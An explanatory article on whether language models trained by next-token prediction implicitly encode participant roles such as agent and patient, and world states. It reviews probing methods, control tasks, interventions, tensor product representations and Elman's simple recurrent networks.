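# Participant roles and world structure learned implicitly through next-token prediction

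## Next-token prediction, participant roles and world structure

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting it so that the piece that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The writing has no labels showing who did what to whom, or how things stand after the events in a passage. Those facts still affect what comes next, and researchers have asked since the small neural networks of the 1990s how much of them a network can learn from prediction alone.

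### The training objective

Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens mostly match words, while other languages often split more finely: Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. For a text of tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, Jurafsky and Martin write the quantity that training reduces, called the loss, as an average over T predictions:

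L = (1/T) · Σₜ −log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ)

The term p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ) is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token, given all the tokens before it. The loss rises steeply as this probability approaches zero. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.001 adds 6.91.

Take the sentence "The courier cut the tape with the knife", and suppose (the numbers are made up) that a half-trained model gives these probabilities:

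| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | courier | 0.0005 | 7.60 |
| The courier | cut | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| The courier cut | the | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| The courier cut the | tape | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The courier cut the tape | with | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| The courier cut the tape with | the | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| The courier cut the tape with the | knife | 0.2 | 1.61 |

The last column adds up to about 25.1, so the average loss over the seven predictions is 3.59. In the final row, the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, with 0.2 on *knife*, perhaps 0.1 on *blade*, 0.05 on *key* and 0.001 on *spoon*. Training then changes the model's weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside it, using gradient descent, a procedure that finds which small change to each weight would lower the loss. If the change raises the probability of *knife* to 0.4, that row's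 loss falls to 0.92 and the average to 3.49. Because probabilities sum to one, the other tokens lose a total of 0.2.

The formula's only target is the next token, and it contains no term for tools, couriers or cutting. Jurafsky and Martin call the method self-supervised because the text itself supplies the target. At every position the model gets the true text so far, even where its own prediction was wrong. The model uses the same weights for every sentence in the training data, so an adjustment made for this courier also changes its predictions about surgeons and cooks.

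### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. In the textbook's chapter on transformers, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe how the network first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs. The list then passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers, and each layer adds to its values. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities.

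Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. For the token at position i, a head compares a "query" computed from that token with a "key" computed from each token up to and including i. It turns the results into weights αᵢⱼ that sum to one, and uses them to mix a third set of lists, the "values" vⱼ:

headᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i

Training sets the weights that produce a head's queries, keys and values, so which tokens it attends to is learned. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate why this is useful with two sentences in which a chicken didn't cross the road, either "because it was too tired" or "because it was too wide". The word *it* refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, and attention lets the hidden state for *it* draw on both nouns.

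Because of the condition j ≤ i, a token's hidden state cannot contain information about later tokens. In the courier sentence, the hidden state of *courier* holds nothing about the tape, which comes later. Only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole sentence. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the hidden state of the closing full stop to represent the sentence in the next-token models GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon.

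Their fourth model, BERT, learned instead through masked-word prediction, which means filling in hidden words from the words on both sides. If the verb is missing from "The courier ___ the tape with the knife", BERT can use *tape* and *knife* to predict *cut*. A next-token model would have to predict the verb from "The courier" alone. Much of the early evidence about roles comes from BERT and its relatives, and that evidence does not automatically apply to models that read in one direction.

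A second distinction is between base models, which have been trained only on prediction, and models that have been trained further. Jurafsky and Martin list three further stages for modern systems: tuning on instructions paired with good responses, tuning on human (or machine) preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Base models make poor assistants. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, an early GPT model was asked to translate "The small dog" into French, but it continued the text in English, with the dog crossing the road.

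Tuning makes it harder to tell where a model's abilities came from. Denning and colleagues left out models tuned on human preferences because preference ratings carry information beyond the distribution of words and sentence structures. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) similarly ask whether a model learns roles during prediction training or only when it is later trained on a role task. An ability found in a base model must come from prediction training or the architecture, while one found only in a chatbot could have come from any stage of training.

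### Who did what to whom

Every event has participants, and linguists call the parts they play participant roles, thematic roles or semantic roles. The Indian grammarian Pāṇini, who wrote sometime between the seventh and fourth centuries BCE, gave rules for relations such as agent, instrument and destination. Jeffrey Gruber and Charles Fillmore developed the modern form of the idea in the 1960s. Five roles matter most here. The examples are slightly shortened from the chapter on semantic roles in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2023).

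| Role | Part played | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | the one who acts | **The waiter** spilled the soup |
| Patient (or theme) | the one acted upon | John broke **the window** |
| Instrument | the thing the agent uses | John broke the window with **a rock** |
| Goal | where a transferred thing ends up | Doris gave the book to **Cary** |
| Beneficiary | the one for whom it happens | Ann makes reservations for **her boss** |

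Linguists use role terms differently and have no agreed list of roles. Some use *patient* only for things that an event changes, like a crushed car, and *theme* for things that it leaves unchanged. Some familiar roles also cover cases that behave differently. English speakers can say that a cook opened a jar with a gadget or that the gadget opened the jar. They can say that Shelly ate a banana with a fork, but not that the fork ate the banana. A researcher therefore has to decide whether the gadget and the fork share a role. Agents are similarly hard to define, since not every agent is alive, willing and the cause of what happens.

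Researchers also disagree about whether such categories exist in people's minds. In *Thematic roles*, Rissman and Majid (2019) reviewed experiments with adults, children and infants, comparisons across languages, and studies of newly emerging sign languages. They concluded that the answer depends on the role, with strong evidence that people are universally disposed to distinguish agent and patient as abstract categories. That makes agent and patient the safest pair to look for in a language model. A model that fails to sort instruments neatly may be failing at a category that linguists also cannot define neatly.

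Participant roles are different from grammatical ones such as subject and object. The two usually line up in simple English sentences, which makes them easy to confuse. Denning and colleagues separate them with sentences about a fight:

- The tiger punched the panther.
- The panther was punched by the tiger.
- The panther punched the tiger.

The tiger is the agent in both the active sentence at the top and the passive sentence below it, although the grammatical subject changes from the tiger to the panther. The last sentence has the same grammar as the top one but describes the opposite event. A network that had learned only to find subjects, and treated every subject as the agent, would identify the panther as the attacker in both the passive sentence and the last one. It would miss that the top two sentences describe the same punch.

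The subject of *break* need not be the agent, even in the active voice. It is an agent in "John broke the window," an instrument in "The rock broke the window," and a patient in "The window broke." With *give*, the thing given and its recipient can appear in either order without changing roles, as in "Doris gave the book to Cary" and "Doris gave Cary the book." Identifying a participant's role therefore requires knowing the verb and the construction, as well as the participant's position and grammatical function.

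However, readers can often work out who did what without using the grammar. In "The ball was kicked by the boy", the nouns are enough, because a ball can't kick a boy. Denning and colleagues point out that everyday text probably contains few cases harder than this. A model could score well on such text by assigning each noun its usual role. Psycholinguists therefore use reversible sentences, in which either participant could plausibly be the agent. In "The chef was pushed by the painter", for example, only the grammar identifies the painter as the one who pushed.

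Reversing a sentence also shows which parts of a transformer have to do the work. Griffiths and Musolesi compare "the dog bit the child" with "the child bit the dog". The embeddings that the network looks up for the words are identical in the two sentences, since a word's embedding ignores its position. Anything that distinguishes biter from bitten must arise further up, where attention combines information across positions. (Dogs bite children more often than the reverse, so this pair is not strictly reversible, but the point about embeddings holds.)

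### Participants that the text leaves out

Some participants in an event never appear in the text. An eating event has an eater and some food, but a sentence about it need not mention either explicitly, according to slides for the University of Washington's *Natural Language Processing (CSE 517)*. "She sliced the bread" doesn't mention a knife. Sentences imply some of these unexpressed participants more firmly than others. Slicing requires some kind of edge, so a slicing tool is certain, but a bread knife is only likely. "The window was broken" suggests that somebody or something broke it, while "The window broke" leaves open whether there was an agent.

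The missing participant matters for next-token prediction because later text may mention it. After "She sliced the bread and put down the", the next word is much more likely to be *knife* than *hammer*. No earlier word names a knife, so the extra probability a model gives *knife* has to come from what it has learned about slicing.

Computer scientists have also used explicit labels to teach programs about participant roles. PropBank, for example, is a collection of sentences in which people labelled the participants of each verb by hand. Next-token prediction doesn't use these labels, so a network can only learn about roles implicitly.

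### World states and how they change

World structure, in the sense that matters here, has two parts: how things stand in a situation, and the rules by which one state of affairs gives way to another. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes such a rule as

sₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | sₜ, aₜ, e)

The next state sₜ₊₁ depends on the present state sₜ, the action aₜ and the environment e, which is the fixed setting. The symbol ~ means the outcome can depend on chance, as when a dropped glass may or may not break. In chess, the state is the position on the board and details such as whose turn it is, and the action is a move. Under the rules, each legal move leads to exactly one new state.

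Zhu's framework distinguishes the state from what an observer receives, which may be only part of it. Text can also leave out part of the state. If Doris gives Cary a book, and Cary puts it in her bag and walks to the station, the book is then at the station, but the reader has to infer this by updating the state after each event. A list of chess moves is easier to work from, because the moves and a known starting position determine the whole board.

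Zhu argues that next-token prediction may teach some of this indirectly, because ordinary text describes many actions and their consequences. He warns that a model can produce plausible sequences and still wrongly predict what an action would do, particularly when the intervention is unfamiliar or the chain of events is long.

One question about next-token prediction is whether a network trained only to predict tokens comes to carry information about the roles participants play and the state of the world their actions produce. Ordinary language constantly links the two. In "Doris gave the book to Cary", Doris is the agent and Cary is the goal, so Cary now has the book. "Cary gave the book to Doris" uses exactly the same words, but Doris ends up with the book. If the story continues with "Then", followed by a name and "opened it at the first page", a good prediction of the name depends on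 who received the book. The state before an event also limits who can be its agent, since a person who doesn't have the book can't hand it over.

A network could learn participant roles or world structure without learning both. It could follow a board game from its list of moves without representing anything like an agent or a patient. It could also identify who gave a book and who received it in a single sentence, but get the book's location wrong three sentences later.

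## What implicit encoding means and how it is tested

An explicit role representation is a slot, label or dedicated unit that a designer provides for a role, such as who did something or whom it was done to, either in the network itself or as a training target. Implicit encoding is information in a network's learned activity and weights that nobody labelled or gave a slot. The network's design doesn't reveal this information, so researchers have to use experiments to find it, and the most obvious experiments are easy to misread.

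### Slots and tensor products

The simplest explicit scheme gives each role its own group of units. If the pattern for *tiger* appears in the agent group, the tiger is the agent. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) calls this a role register and lists many early networks that used one. In a model by McClelland and Kawamoto, for example, every input sentence had a subject, a verb, an object and a *with*-phrase, and the main word of each had its own group of units. Each output unit stood for a combination of a noun feature, a verb feature and a role, so the training targets included the roles.

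Slots are easy to read, but a network with three of them has no place for a fourth role. Smolensky's alternative is to spread the roles over all the units. Each participant (the "filler") and each role gets its own list of numbers, or vector. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. It then adds up the results for all the participants. In Smolensky's notation, a structure with fillers fᵢ in roles rᵢ becomes

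Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

where ⊗ is the multiplication just described, called the tensor product.

Suppose *tiger* is (2, 1), *panther* is (1, 3), the agent role is (1, 1) and the patient role is (1, −1).

| Structure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tiger as agent | (2, 2, 1, 1) |
| Panther as patient | (1, −1, 3, −3) |
| Sum: the tiger punched the panther | (3, 1, 4, −2) |
| Sum: the panther punched the tiger | (3, −1, 4, 2) |

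Including the roles gives the two sentences different sums, from which the network can recover the participants. Adding only the animals' vectors would have given (3, 4) for both sentences and lost the difference between attacker and victim. In (3, 1, 4, −2), half the sum of each pair of numbers gives the attacker. The results are (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which form the tiger's vector, (2, 1). Half the difference within each pair gives the victim, the panther, (1, 3). Smolensky proved that this kind of recovery is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others.

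Slots are a special case. If the agent role is (1, 0) and the patient role is (0, 1), the sum for the tiger's attack is (2, 1, 1, 3), where the first and third numbers depend only on the agent and the second and fourth only on the patient. In the earlier version, every number mixed the two participants, so someone inspecting that network one unit at a time would find no agent unit, although the agent can be recovered exactly.

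A tensor product is an explicit representation if a designer builds it, and an implicit encoding if a network learns the same arrangement through training. Smolensky uses "role" more broadly than linguists do, and counts "third letter in the word" as a role.

### The argument that structure is necessary

Smolensky's work began as a response to an attack on neural networks as models of the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic: the ability to have some thoughts comes with the ability to have certain others. An English speaker who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had only memorised a phrase book, however, could learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

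Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that the two thoughts about John and the girl have the same parts, arranged differently. They considered a network that instead has one feature for "John as agent" and another for "the girl as patient", which records the roles correctly. But if each feature is an indivisible unit, "John as agent" is no more closely related to "John as patient" than to "has a handle". A network could have either "John" feature without the other, so the scheme doesn't explain why people always have both.

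*Systematicity redux* describes the dilemma this leaves for defenders of neural networks. If networks can't explain systematic thought, they fail as a theory of the mind. If they explain it by implementing a system of structured symbols, they aren't an alternative to one.

A network might acquire structured representations through training, without a designer supplying them. For research on language models, the implementation option would then be a discovery rather than an embarrassment. But the network could instead learn thousands of unrelated features like "John as agent". Researchers can therefore apply Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument to each trained network by testing whether its code for the tiger as agent shares parts with its code for the tiger as patient.

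Smolensky anticipated the objection that a network would learn suitable representations on its own, much as a child does. He thought the learning methods of 1990 were too weak for this, and that even if they succeeded, someone would still have to explain how the resulting representations worked.

*Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2019) gives an explanation of this kind for one trained network. The network was recurrent, meaning it read its input one word at a time and updated a single hidden state after each word. Nothing in its design favoured tensor products. It learned to turn commands such as "jump opposite left" into actions, in this case turn left, turn left, jump, and it got 98.5% of the test commands completely right.

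The researchers then trained a second network, called ROLE, to reproduce the first network's hidden states using only sums of fillers multiplied by roles. ROLE had 50 role vectors and learned which one to assign to each word. When the researchers replaced the original hidden states with ROLE's reconstructions, the first network still produced the correct actions 94.8% of the time. The best role scheme they had designed by hand, based on each word's neighbours, gave 44.0%, and numbering the words from left to right gave 6.7%. Some of the learned roles were easy to interpret. ROLE used one only for the word *and*, and another only in commands containing *after*, which means that the two actions must swap order.

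Soulos and colleagues also edited the hidden states directly. They took the hidden state for "jump opposite left", subtracted the product for *opposite* and added the product for *around*. If their analysis was right, the network should then carry out "jump around left". Such edits produced the expected actions with high accuracy, even when the researchers made several in a row.

This shows that a network can learn role-like structure without being given it, but the training was very different from next-token prediction on ordinary text. Strict rules determine the correct actions for every command, and the learned roles mostly record a word's position within a command rather than who acts on whom. When the researchers applied ROLE to four networks that encode English sentences, they found no evidence of this structure. They didn't test transformers, because ROLE needs a single vector for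 the whole input and a transformer has one for each token.

### Four tests, from weaker to stronger

Evidence that a language model implicitly encodes roles or world states can pass up to four tests:

1. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states, can read the information out.
2. The probe does better than simple features of the input would allow.
3. Changing the information inside the model changes its output in the predicted way.
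4. These results hold on unfamiliar cases, such as new verbs or a different sentence structure.

A model could pass the first tests on the list and fail later ones. For example, it might encode information about agents that never affects its predictions, or use that information only for verbs that appear thousands of times in its training data.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), similarly distinguishes representational evidence, about what a model's activity encodes, from mechanistic evidence, about whether the model uses that information. It describes mechanistic evidence as the strongest kind but also the scarcest, partly because collecting it requires access to a model's weights. The third kind, behavioural evidence, comes from the model's outputs alone.

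### A definition of a world model

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) turns several of these tests into a formal definition. A short story in which Doris gives Cary a book can illustrate its symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the story |
|---|---|---|
| W | the world | Doris, Cary, the book and everything around them |
| X | the data the network receives | the text of the story |
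| Z | the network's internal activity | the hidden states at some layer |
| Y | the network's output | probabilities for the next token |
| M | a simplified record of the world | who has the book |

Their diagram has two rows. In the top row, the network maps the text X to the hidden states Z and then to the output Y. In the bottom row, the world W is below X and the record M is below Z. An arrow goes up from W to X because somebody observed the events and wrote them down.

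There are now two routes from the world to the record. The direct route, a function called φ₁, goes straight from the situation to the answer "Cary has the book". The indirect route goes up to the text, across to the hidden states, and down to the record through a function g, which plays the part of a probe. The hidden states contain a world model if both routes give the same answer:

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

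Here α stands for writing the text, f₁ is the network's processing up to the chosen layer, and ∘ means that the function on the right is applied first. Real networks make mistakes, so the two routes only need to agree approximately.

Without further restrictions, almost any network would qualify, because a sufficiently complicated g could recover the words of the story from the hidden states and then compute who has the book. Li and colleagues therefore require g to be simple, for example linear, meaning that it can only multiply the numbers in the hidden state by fixed weights and add them up. The direct function φ₁ must also be simple, or at least something a person can understand.

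They then add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could compute the record directly from the input. This condition can be hard to meet because tables of how often words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography and of relations such as country and capital. A network given such tables as input could contain the same map without having learned it.

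A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function could get the record from the output. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative doesn't meet this test when its hidden states contain the reviewer's opinion, because its output already gives that opinion. The same problem can arise in next-token prediction. Just before the story names the person who opens the book, a good model's output already favours Cary, so finding "Cary has the book" one layer earlier adds little. *Emergent* here doesn't mean that the ability appeared suddenly during training. Griffiths and Musolesi instead call role information *decodable* if a probe can extract it from a frozen model, and *emergent* only if it comes from the weights that prediction training produced in the transformer's layers, not from embeddings adjusted afterwards.

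Finally, a world model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output. Li and colleagues cite a network that Radford and others trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the review was positive or negative. The network generated positive text when the researchers held this unit at one value and negative text when they held it at another. The unit determined the tone of the text, though not the next character. Li and colleagues call a world model causally complete if it fully determines the output. They doubt that anyone will find a complete world model in a system like ChatGPT.

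The definition covers the state of a situation but not the effects of actions, which are left to future work. A network could meet it by recording that Cary has the book, without containing any general rule about what giving does. The definition also allows for "local" world models, which work only for some kinds of input. Li and colleagues think such models may be the most that researchers can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

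### Why a high probe score proves little

Researchers train a probe on examples with known answers. They might give it the hidden states for a few thousand sentences, along with each sentence's agent, and then measure its accuracy on new sentences. A high score could mean that the model encodes agents, but there are at least three other explanations.

The probe may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with ELMo, an earlier language model. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from ELMo's hidden states. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could only succeed by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity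 as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One intermediate layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One intermediate layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do about equally well on the real task, but the large one with an intermediate layer did almost as well on meaningless tags, so we can learn very little about ELMo from its 97.3%. In a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this type did slightly better on the random version than on the real one. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity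 (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's accuracy may be higher simply because a probe can identify each word more easily from it.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, criticise control tasks because giving each word one fixed tag removes the ambiguity of real language and may leave a rather trivial task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that probes did much worse on random tags when given hidden states from an untrained network instead of a trained one, so the control score depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. Researchers still use the method, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a check on probes. Selectivity is not enough for participant roles, however. A probe that always picks the first noun as the agent hasn't memorised particular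 words, so a control that tests for memorised words would not detect it.

A probe can also score well on a network that has learned nothing. An untrained transformer with random weights still passes on scrambled information about the words and their order, and a probe can learn to unscramble some of it. In their study of roles, Griffiths and Musolesi trained only the word embeddings and final answering layer of such networks, which scored between 24 and 26 out of 100. Only a score above that baseline can be attributed to prediction training.

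Even if the model itself encodes the information, it may not use it. Li and colleagues describe a simple way this could happen, in which one part of a layer's activity contains the world model and later layers use only the other part. A probe would find the world model, but deleting it would not change the network's output. A linear probe may well also find a pattern that matches a simple fact about the world by accident, because hidden states contain thousands of numbers.

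### Measuring a score against a floor and a ceiling

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe score with two other numbers. The floor is the score that simple features of the input can already achieve. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could achieve from the full input. The normalised score is then

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For roles, suppose that a probe identifies the agent correctly in 93% of sentences. In everyday English the agent usually comes first, so imagine that guessing "the first noun is the agent" is right 90% of the time. If the text always makes the agent clear, the ceiling is 1.00, and the probe recovers

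(0.93 − 0.90) / (1.00 − 0.90) = 0.30

or 30% of the available range. Now imagine a probe that scores 0.93 on reversible sentences, half of them active and half passive. Guessing the first noun is right only half the time, so the probe recovers (0.93 − 0.50) / (1.00 − 0.50), or 86%. The raw scores are identical, but the evidence from the balanced sentences is much stronger. If a probe scored 0.85 on the everyday sentences, its normalised score would be negative, and a one-line rule would have beaten it.

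The result depends on which features the floor includes. A slightly longer rule, which also checks for *was* and *by*, could find the agent in nearly all of the balanced sentences, so even a perfect probe would barely beat a floor based on that rule. But the rule is itself a small piece of grammar, which is what the researcher wanted to find in the model. Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe scores and, when the choice isn't obvious, reporting several floors from simple to rich.

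The available range can shrink from either end. If the agent always comes first in a collection of text, the floor rises to meet the ceiling. The ceiling falls in sentences like "The window was broken", which don't identify who broke the window. Garg gives an example of a falling ceiling, using small transformers trained to estimate an effect from several studies. On data where random error made up more of the variation, the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and a probe's score for one internal quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The probe recovered about the same share of the range (78% before and 82% after), so its lower score doesn't show that the models' representations had become worse.

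The method gives mixed results when applied to published work on language models, including well-known probes of geography and the board game Othello. One set of probes had predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg found that a simple classifier using only short sequences from the conversation text scored 0.92 to 0.98. The role-played users' wording revealed these attributes, so the probe scores can't show whether the model represented anything about the users.

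Griffiths and Musolesi use the same form of formula for roles, but with different reference points. The lower limit is the performance of an untrained transformer, and the upper limit is the performance of the same model after full training on the role task. The upper limit rises when a larger model learns the task better, so a falling score doesn't necessarily mean that the larger model learned less about roles from prediction training. For the same reason, their scores can't be compared directly with Garg's.

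### Interventions

Probing alone can't show that a model uses what it encodes, and Garg's formula isn't meant to. To show that, researchers have to intervene by changing the model's internal activity and checking what happens to the output. Van Duijn and colleagues list three common methods: deleting part of the activity (ablation), replacing it with activity from a different input (patching), and pushing it in a direction that a probe has found (steering).

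An intervention is most informative when it tests a specific prediction. Suppose a model reads "The tiger punched the panther", and a researcher changes its hidden states so that a probe now identifies the panther as the agent. If the text continues "The one who got hurt was the", the model should become more likely to write *tiger*. Its other predictions, such as that the animals fought, should stay roughly the same. A random change of the same size should not have this effect. If it does, the intervention shows only that disturbing the hidden states changes the output.

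*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) draws on philosophical accounts in which something inside a model represents X only if it helps cause the model's behaviour towards X, in a way that explains why that behaviour succeeds. The paper's main example comes from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a pattern of activity that responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised this activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

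Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model actively uses the pattern. The experiment shows that the pattern can affect the output, but ten times the normal maximum is far outside ordinary use, so the result is weaker evidence about how the model normally produces its answers. Small changes that alter the output in specific, correct ways, as in the edits by Soulos and colleagues, are more convincing evidence.

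Failed interventions are also difficult to interpret. Li and colleagues point out that a transformer may write and read a world model at several layers. Changing it at only one layer might have no effect because later layers restore the original information.

### Unfamiliar cases

Probes and interventions can succeed on sentences that resemble the training examples and fail on others, so researchers hold back some types of sentence for testing. For example, they could train a probe only on active sentences and test it on reversible passives. A probe that had learned "the first noun is the agent" would be wrong almost every time, while one that uses a general code for agents would still work.

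Garg, for example, reanalysed probes that earlier researchers had trained to detect whether statements were true. On statements comparing two numbers, a classifier that saw only the wording scored 0.97 to 0.99, so the probes' success there was weak evidence that they detected truth. But when Garg trained this classifier on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.49, which is about chance. The published probes scored 0.97 when trained and tested the same way, and the wording of number comparisons can't explain that result.

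The model itself also needs to be tested on new cases. Soulos and colleagues define full systematic generalisation as correctly handling any new combination of familiar parts. A model that has often read about tigers attacking and panthers fleeing should also handle sentences in which panthers attack and tigers flee. If it can't, a probe trained on typical sentences may have found knowledge about tigers, which helps with prediction but isn't a representation of agents.

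### What behaviour can show

Behavioural tests score a model's output without examining its internals. They work on any system, including commercial models whose weights are secret, and researchers can compare the results with people's. They also show whether an ability affects what the model does, which a probe score doesn't.

But correct answers can come from different processes. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, without containing a model of the game. A language model might similarly have seen a test question and its answer during training, or rely on a shortcut. Researchers can make these explanations less likely by changing details of the test. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss a classic test in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate to a different cupboard while he is away, and the question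 is where he will look for it. If the cupboard doors are transparent, the right answer changes, although most of the text stays the same.

A model may also fail a test despite having the ability it measures. Van Duijn and colleagues compare language models with children, who may fail such a test because they don't understand the question. A model's accuracy can depend on how probable the correct answer is as text. In one experiment that Van Duijn and colleagues cite, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a probable sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was improbable. In a test of roles, a model might therefore fail on "The man bit the dog" because the event is unusual, even if it can follow the grammar.

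The choice between asking questions and measuring probabilities matters most for base models. A researcher could ask, "Who was hurt, the tiger or the panther? Answer A or B." To answer correctly, the model must identify the victim, recognise that the text calls for an answer, and produce it in the required format. A base model may fail at the format but still assign the right animal a higher probability when continuing an ordinary sentence. Measuring those probabilities directly is therefore the fairer test of what the model learned from next-token prediction, and asking questions can't replace it (*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, 2023).

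Probabilities still need careful comparison, because a model may be biased toward one word whatever its role. Suppose (with made-up numbers) that after "The tiger punched the panther. The one who got hurt was the", a model gives *panther* a probability of 0.30 and *tiger* 0.10. With the animals swapped in the first sentence, it gives *panther* 0.24 and *tiger* 0.16. *Panther* goes from three times as likely as *tiger* to one and a half times as likely, so the model is sensitive to the swap. A test that counted only the top choice would miss this, because the model's bias toward *panther* is strong enough to keep that word on top both times.

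## How small predictive networks learn event participants from contingencies

A contingency is a statistical dependence, such as how much likelier a knife becomes when the cutting happens in a restaurant. Suppose a network reads about 100 cuttings, each done with either a knife or an axe (the counts are invented):

| Place | Cuttings | With a knife | Probability of a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | 50 | 48 | 0.96 |
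| Forest | 50 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Both together | 100 | 53 | 0.53 |

If the network ignores the place, it can do no better than give *knife* a probability of 0.53 every time, for an average loss of 0.69 on the tool. Using the place lets it give *knife* 0.96 in restaurants and 0.10 in forests, which lowers the average loss to 0.25. Gradient descent therefore favours weights that keep information about the place until the network predicts the tool, even though training includes no explicit signal that places matter for tools.

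The calculation doesn't require a general idea of an instrument. A network could learn that knives go with restaurants and axes with forests without treating the two tools as playing the same part in an event. Small networks are useful for studying the difference between learning such pairings and learning a general role, because researchers can write all the training data and so know which contingencies are there to learn.

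### Elman's simple recurrent network

To use the place, a network needs some memory of it. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, provided this with a simple recurrent network, which has input, hidden, output and context units. It handles each word in the same way:

1. The input units receive the current word. The context units hold a copy of the hidden units' activity from the previous word. (Before the first word, they are all set to 0.5.)
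2. The input and context units together activate the hidden units.
3. The hidden units activate the output units, which give the prediction for the next word.
4. The training procedure compares this prediction with the word that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.
5. The network copies the new hidden activity into the context units, ready for the next word.

In "boy chases girl", the hidden activity at *chases* depends on that word and on the hidden state copied from *boy*. The activity at *girl* then depends on both earlier words, although the network has copied only the state from *chases*. A transformer can use attention to access the hidden state of any earlier token, but this network has to fit everything it keeps into a single list of numbers.

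One of Elman's early tests used strings of letters. The consonants *b*, *d* and *g* came in random order, but fixed vowels followed each one, making *ba*, *dii* and *guuu*. The network couldn't predict which consonant would come next, but it did predict the vowels, how many would follow, and when another consonant was due. A network can therefore learn from prediction what kind of item comes next even when the exact item is random.

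A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words, and ran them together without breaks. Each word had an arbitrary code that carried no information about its similarity to other words. After six passes through the text, the network's predictions were close to the true probabilities of the possible next words, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 (1 would mean identical proportions).

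Elman then averaged the hidden activity for each word and grouped the words by similarity. The grouping separated nouns from verbs, and living things from objects. Humans, large animals, small animals, foods and breakable things each formed a group. Elman also replaced *man* with a new word, *zog*, wherever it occurred. Without further training, the hidden activity for *zog* had the same position relative to the other words as *man* had.

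These groups contain information about which things can take part in which events. But a role belongs to an entity in a particular event, so the individual occurrences are more relevant than the averages. For *boy*, the hidden states from the beginnings of sentences mostly clustered together, as did those from the ends, and the same was true of *girl*. The two clusters could reflect either role (agent or patient) or position, because the training sentences included no passives and a noun's position nearly always matched its role. The boy does the chasing in "boy chases girl" and is chased in "girl chases boy". Elman's simpler explanation is that a noun at the end of a sentence follows a verb, while a noun at the beginning follows the end of an unrelated sentence.

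Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, used sentences in which position is less helpful. One test sentence began "boys who Mary chases". In the simple sentences the network had learned, an object always followed *chases*, but here the object, *boys*, has already appeared. After *chases*, the network correctly predicted a verb to go with *boys* rather than another noun. Even before *chases* appeared, the words "boys who Mary" led it to favour verbs that require an object.

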